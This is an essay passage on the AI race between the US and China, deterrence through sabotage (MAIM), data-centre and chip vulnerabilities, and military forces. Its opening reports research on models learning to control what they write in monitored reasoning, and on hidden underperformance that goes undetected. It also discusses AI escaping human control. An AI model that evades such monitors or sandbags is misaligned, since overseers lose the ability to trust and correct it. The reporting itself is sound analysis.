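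But the comparison between the two OpenAI models is also worrying, because the newer, more capable one behaved worse. OpenAI saw that the problem had grown late in training but couldn't find the exact cause. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable if models learn to control what they write in it. In another METR experiment, a small amount of extra training raised the share of cases in which models could do this from 2.9 per cent to a still low 8.8 per cent.

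So engineering seems able to prevent many of the break-ins, but it has not yet dealt with hidden underperformance. Nobody can know from either result whether the same methods would control a superintelligence. Even the companies in the race are cautious about this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, because it is uncertain whether AI will do what people intend. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits on their models' capabilities, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

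If the optimists are right, a country could gain by racing, but would be wise to use part of its lead to make the AI reliable. A country nine months ahead could spend six months on testing and still be first, which a one-month lead wouldn't allow. If Christiano is right, the winner of the race would be the first country to lose control of its AI, and the country that came second wouldn't be safe either.

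### A race that nobody wins

The physicist Max Tegmark calls this second possibility a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either one builds the AI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up ahead of its rival.

Mateusz sets out four claims that the case for racing usually combines. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, and the third is that the United States could get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Someone can accept all three and still reject the fourth, which is that trying to get the advantage would remain America's best choice after China and others had reacted.

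Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject it in *The Manhattan Trap*, a report that Mateusz cites. They start from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, each government has a reason to cut corners on safety and to attack a rival that is about to win. Even a successful race, run to protect democracy, might leave power with a few officials and company heads.

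By racing, a country could increase its chance of being first but reduce its chance of gaining anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of obeying its owner if its builders were racing and a 90 per cent chance if they took more care.

| Policy | Chance of being first | Chance of being first with an AI that obeys | Chance that nobody controls the first AI |
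|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Both slow down | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| Only the rival slows down | 80% | 56% | 26% |
| Only this country slows down | 20% | 18% | 26% |

With these numbers, the country does better if both slow down than if both race, even though its chance of being first falls from 60 to 50 per cent. But it does better still if it races while its rival slows down, and worst if it slows down alone. Slowing down alone would also hardly reduce the danger, since the rival would probably finish first with an AI built in a hurry. This is the best argument for racing, and also why an agreement to slow down would need a way to check that both sides kept to it.

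Advocates of racing often say that China will race whatever the United States does. Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party that it wants this kind of AI, and warns that an American crash programme might cause the race it was meant to win. Chan's testimony a year later also suggests that Chinese leaders had other priorities. But governments can change their minds quickly, and sometimes without announcing it. Bauschard, who is sceptical of the race, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

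The race could also end without either superintelligence or disaster. Mateusz considers what would happen if neither country could gain a decisive advantage soon enough, or at all. The two countries might progress at about the same rate and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and better weapons on both sides. Or the United States might become strong enough to win a war against China, but only with heavy losses, so it would still have to bargain. In either case, both countries would have spent a great deal and taken large risks for a position not much better than the one they started from.

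How much of its lead a country would lose by slowing down depends partly on how its rival has been keeping up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that the important figure is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States by distillation, smuggling and spying. If most of China's progress depends on American models, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States could take more care without losing much of its lead. If most of that progress is homegrown, China could use the slowdown to overtake the United States.

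## Would a country with the best AI still need a navy and an air force?

A country with the best AI would still have to protect the buildings, power supplies and factories that its AI depends on. Rivals could attack all of these with ordinary weapons, so a country with better AI would also have more to defend.

### What AI runs on

The best models run on huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The largest data centres use about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a 2025 study of a sample of the world's AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

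The chips come from even fewer places. Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC plans to invest another $100 billion in the United States, according to Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026). But Taiwan's economy minister thinks American production is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

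Fast memory and advanced packaging may be scarcer than logic chips. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, and advanced packaging to join the memory to the logic. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic production, but over 90 per cent of its fast memory and advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI. South Korean companies make most of this memory, and TSMC does most of the packaging in Taiwan. A chip factory in Arizona would be much less useful in a war if its chips still had to cross the Pacific for packaging.

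Finished chips usually travel by air, but Taiwan's factories run on fuel that arrives by sea. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and the island stores only about 11 days' supply of gas. A fleet that stopped the gas tankers could therefore cut the world's supply of new AI chips without attacking the chip factories. Data centres elsewhere would keep running, so a country that already had plenty of chips would feel the loss gradually.

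AI also needs connections to the people who use it. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* explains that when American troops use an AI model such as Claude, the computing usually happens in a secure Amazon cloud, not on their ship or aircraft. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, and satellites could replace only a small part of that capacity.

### Attacks on data centres and cables

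On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. All three sites went offline, which disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

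Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the others. But in Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went down. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the UAE is now considering underground data centres.

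Iran's data centres came under attack too. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one that belonged to a state-run bank in Tehran.

It isn't clear that American forces were using the Amazon sites, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew either way. Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have chosen them because they were large, fragile and had no air defences of their own. Defenders intercepted most of the thousands of missiles and drones Iran fired at the two countries, but the few that reached data centres did damage that Amazon still hadn't repaired six months later.

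A trained AI model can survive the destruction of a data centre if its owner keeps copies of the files elsewhere. The attack mainly destroys chips, so the owner can run fewer copies of the AI.

Ships have damaged several undersea cables in recent years, but showing that a government was responsible is harder. In November 2026 a Finnish court jailed the Russian captain of the cargo ship Fitburg and one of his crew for aggravated sabotage of two telecommunications cables, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). The captain received three and a half years, according to Euronews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage* (2026). Taiwan jailed the Chinese captain of another ship in 2025 for cutting a cable to its Penghu islands.

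A crew's conviction doesn't prove that Moscow or Beijing ordered the damage, so these cases don't count as documented military attacks. They also show the limits of prosecution. The Eagle S, a Russia-linked tanker, cut several cables on Christmas Day 2024. Finnish judges revived a case against three of its officers in August 2026, but the men had already left the country (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). NATO has sent frigates and patrol aircraft to the Baltic since January 2025, because a warship can sometimes stop a crew before it drags an anchor across a cable.

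### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to attack each other's AI projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and they could do so in increasingly violent steps.

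| Step | Example | Does it need conventional forces? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI company's internal messages | No |
| Covert sabotage | Blackmailing an employee to corrupt the training data, or making chips fail more often | No |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | No |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres or their power plants | Usually |
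| Wider war | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI | Yes |

They think the first three steps would probably be enough. But they argue that no project could protect itself from the fourth, because nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Its owner would struggle to cool it or add many more chips later, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

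According to the proposal, the great powers are already in this standoff, whether or not they have noticed, and should make it more stable. They could agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and promise not to fortify the sites. The model for the last idea is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

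The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a similar idea in its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction" while dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

### Why the threat might fail

A government that wanted to stop a rival in time would need to know when to act. A country knows when it has been hit by a nuclear weapon, but AI development has no such clear moment. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney points out that a country could add computing power a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious reason to strike. One suggested threshold is the point at which AI improves itself. But even with Anthropic's help, METR couldn't measure precisely how much faster the company's AI was improving,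 and foreign spies would probably know less.

Delaney also gives the reply that vague threats can work. Nobody has published the exact point at which a NATO country would shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably send more jets if it knew that none would ever be shot down. A rival could also begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show the leader that it was getting close to the limit.

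A second problem is that the threat works only if everyone believes it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival might not notice what was happening, understand it, or dare to act. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964.

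The leader could also make its computers harder to attack by hiding them, burying them or training one model across many smaller sites, though this would be slower and less efficient. Mowshowitz expects hacking to get harder once AI companies defend themselves seriously, and human saboteurs to become less useful as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors. He also doubts that a few months' delay would achieve much.

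Whether a delay matters depends on how far behind the saboteur is. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a six-month delay would nearly eliminate the American lead. A country five years behind would have to repeat the sabotage many times, against a target that was better defended each time.

The most serious objection is that physical attacks could start a war between nuclear powers. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI and protect their own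 by dispersing, hiding and defending it.

Mazarr's argument relies partly on his belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no government will ever suddenly have to choose between attacking and losing. If progress is much faster than he expects, his promises would be hardest to keep when they mattered most.

Delaney roughly estimates the odds in the American–Chinese case. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

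The lower steps seem quite likely, since governments already spy on and hack each other. Missile strikes seem likely mainly against countries that can't retaliate as strongly. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons. But Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers in 2025 despite Russia's nuclear arsenal, so a country that feared for its survival might take the risk.

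### Who could reach the data centres?

If the threat of sabotage works, the countries that can carry it out have a veto over who may build superintelligence. If hacking is enough, that veto depends on skill at hacking. But the country with the best AI would probably also become the hardest to hack, and its rivals would then have to rely on missiles, aircraft and submarines. In that case a lead in AI would make conventional forces more important, at least until that lead produced weapons that could defeat them.

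The veto would also be unequal. The United States has long-range bombers, submarines with cruise missiles, and bases in Japan and Guam, so it could reach many Chinese data centres with conventional weapons. China would find it much harder to reach one in Texas. It could fire a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, but the Americans couldn't tell whether the warhead was nuclear until it landed. Smuggling in drones by lorry, as Ukraine did in Russia, might be a better option.

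A small rich country would be in the weakest position. American companies are building a very large AI site in the UAE as part of the Stargate project. Suppose the UAE used it to train the best AI in the world. Cheap Iranian drones could arrive within a few hours, and the AI would need much longer to design new defences and get them built. Until then, the UAE would depend on the air defences it already had or on an ally's.

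### What ships and aircraft are for

Navies and air forces also do many jobs unrelated to protecting AI. The table shows the extent to which better AI could replace ships and aircraft in five of these jobs.

| Task | With software alone | With cheaper machines | What would still be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Disrupts ports for days or weeks | Closes waters near a friendly coast | Searching ships far from home, or keeping a route open |
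| Moving troops | No | Crewless cargo ships and aircraft | Carrying heavy loads through defended waters |
| Holding territory | No | Partly, with robots on the ground | Governing people who resist |
| Reassuring allies | Partly, by sharing AI | Partly, by supplying drones | Showing a willingness to take losses |
| Striking at a distance | Some targets that rely on computers | Most unprotected targets | Destroying deep bunkers |

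A blockade stops ships from reaching an enemy's ports. Software can also disrupt shipping. In 2017, Russian malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, crippling terminals around the world and costing Maersk up to $300 million. But the company had its main systems running again in about ten days, and its ships could sail throughout. Cheap drones and missiles can do more. Iran used them to choke off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Ukraine used them to push back Russia's fleet.

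Keeping a shipping route open is harder than closing it, because the defender has to protect every ship, while the attacker only has to frighten crews and insurers. AI could make cheap interceptors and crewless escorts much better at protecting ships, but some kind of escort would still have to travel with them. A country that depends on imported fuel or chips couldn't keep its routes open with drones on its own coast.

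Even an army made up entirely of robots would need transport, and the main difficulty in moving an army is its weight. Ships carried about nine-tenths of American equipment and supplies to the Gulf before the 1991 war. The C-17, a large transport aircraft, can carry only one M1 tank, so an armoured brigade with 87 tanks would need 87 flights for the tanks alone. AI could plan the loading and sail the ships without crews. It could also reduce the weight by letting drones replace some tanks, which may help more.

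Software can't hold territory either. A government could use AI to watch a town's cameras and phones from abroad, but it would need people or machines in the town to arrest anyone, guard a bridge or distribute food. Robots might eventually do much of this, but the government would need many of them and would have to deliver and repair them.

Reassuring allies is different because it depends on what other people believe. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea. They would help in a war, and they also make American promises more believable, because an attack that killed thousands of them would put great pressure on any president to fight. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about the small American garrison in Cold War Berlin, which could not have stopped the Soviet army. Losing a thousand drones wouldn't create the same pressure. But excellent AI-run missile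 defences could reassure an ally in another way, since it might prefer protection that works to soldiers stationed there mainly to be at risk.

AI would replace more ships and aircraft in long-distance strikes than in any other role, but it would not replace all of them. The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme allow a rough comparison between software and bombers. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz without any aircraft, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. In June 2025 seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs, each weighing more than 13 tonnes, on Natanz and on Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. Experts disagree about how far this set the programme back. A Shahed drone carries around 50 kilograms of explosive, so even hundreds of them could not replace the bombers at Fordow. Cheap drones are much better suited to attacking refineries,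 radars and parked aircraft.

Across the five tasks, AI seems more likely to change which ships and aircraft a country needs than to remove the need for them. A country could manage with fewer large warships with large crews and more small machines, particularly if it only wanted to defend its own coast. To fight across an ocean, it would still need large ships or aircraft to get there. Superintelligence might invent a completely different way to move heavy things or destroy bunkers, but nobody can plan a navy around that yet.

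### What governments are buying

Both leading AI powers are still buying ships and aircraft. For fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon requested about $61 billion for aircraft and related systems, $48 billion for ships and other sea power, and $1.8 billion for AI. Its requests for autonomous weapons have since grown very quickly, from $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026 to about $54 billion for drones and other autonomous weapons in 2027, compared with about $66 billion for shipbuilding that year. Congress often changes these requests, and the categories differ from year to year.

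Most of that $54 billion would pay for machines and the forces that use them, not for better AI models. The Pentagon's contracts with leading AI companies have been much smaller. In July 2025 it offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. Together, the four contracts would pay for at most about a third of a new destroyer. But that comparison understates how much AI the Pentagon gets, because private investors have paid to develop the models. Spending on other military AI is in secret budgets or included in the cost of the aircraft and ships that use it.

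China announced a defence budget of about 1.9 trillion yuan (roughly $277 billion) for 2026, 7 per cent more than the year before. It doesn't publish how much goes to ships, aircraft or AI, and the Pentagon thinks the real total is much higher. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University estimated from purchasing records that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, though that estimate is now old. China put its third aircraft carrier into service in November 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have nine by 2035.

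These purchases suggest that neither government is relying on the strong version of the claim. But they are weak evidence against it, because governments have other reasons to keep buying the same things.

Habit is one reason a country might keep buying ships and aircraft it no longer needs. Admirals who have spent their careers on one kind of ship may be slow to see that it has become obsolete. In the late 1930s the leading navies were still ordering battleships, even though carrier aircraft were about to make them much less important. Japan's Yamato, one of the two largest battleships ever built, entered service in December 1941, and American aircraft sank it in 1945.

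Political and commercial interests also protect existing programmes. American law requires the navy to keep at least 11 aircraft carriers. Lockheed Martin buys parts for the F-35 from suppliers in almost every state, so cancelling the aircraft would eliminate jobs in most senators' home states.

Long lead times make the budgets even harder to interpret. The US Navy ordered the carrier Gerald R. Ford in 2008, received it in 2017 and expects it to last about 50 years. Much of today's spending follows from decisions officials made before ChatGPT's release. A government that accepted the strong version tomorrow might still take years to change its budget, and it might keep its fleet in case it was wrong.

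### Keeping options open

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy of September 2026 starts from this kind of uncertainty. According to Clark's summary, it lists five things that nobody knows: whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether countries could agree to hold back, whether anyone could suppress a rival's AI programme, how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth the risk, and whether humans could live safely alongside it.

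RAND compares seven strategies, and which is best depends on the answers. In one, the United States leads in AI and suppresses everyone else's AI. In another, it develops safe superintelligence together with China. A third relies on competition between companies to make AI safe, which Clark thinks is closest to current American policy. The most pessimistic strategy is to build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive an AI catastrophe.

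RAND recommends spending money now to keep the country's options open. Besides overhauling its security institutions, the government would invest in AI safety, learn to track AI projects and computing power at home and abroad, develop ways to verify that others keep agreements, and prepare emergency plans. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter enemies whose forces use AI.

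Keeping ships and aircraft fits this approach because it preserves options. In the strategy that RAND calls "Deterrence", the United States would stop its own most advanced AI work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. It couldn't choose that strategy later if it had already scrapped its bombers and submarines. Software can change in weeks, but a closed shipyard may take many years to reopen, so giving up a fleet too early would be harder to correct than keeping it too long.

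That argument is strongest for ships and aircraft that can take new equipment. Boeing built the last B-52 bomber in 1962, and the US Air Force plans to fly the type into the 2050s with new engines, radar and missiles. Such an old bomber could carry weapons that AI hasn't designed yet, if it could stay out of range of the enemy's new weapons. But the argument doesn't justify every ship, because money spent on a vulnerable carrier can't be spent on drones, air defences or safer AI.
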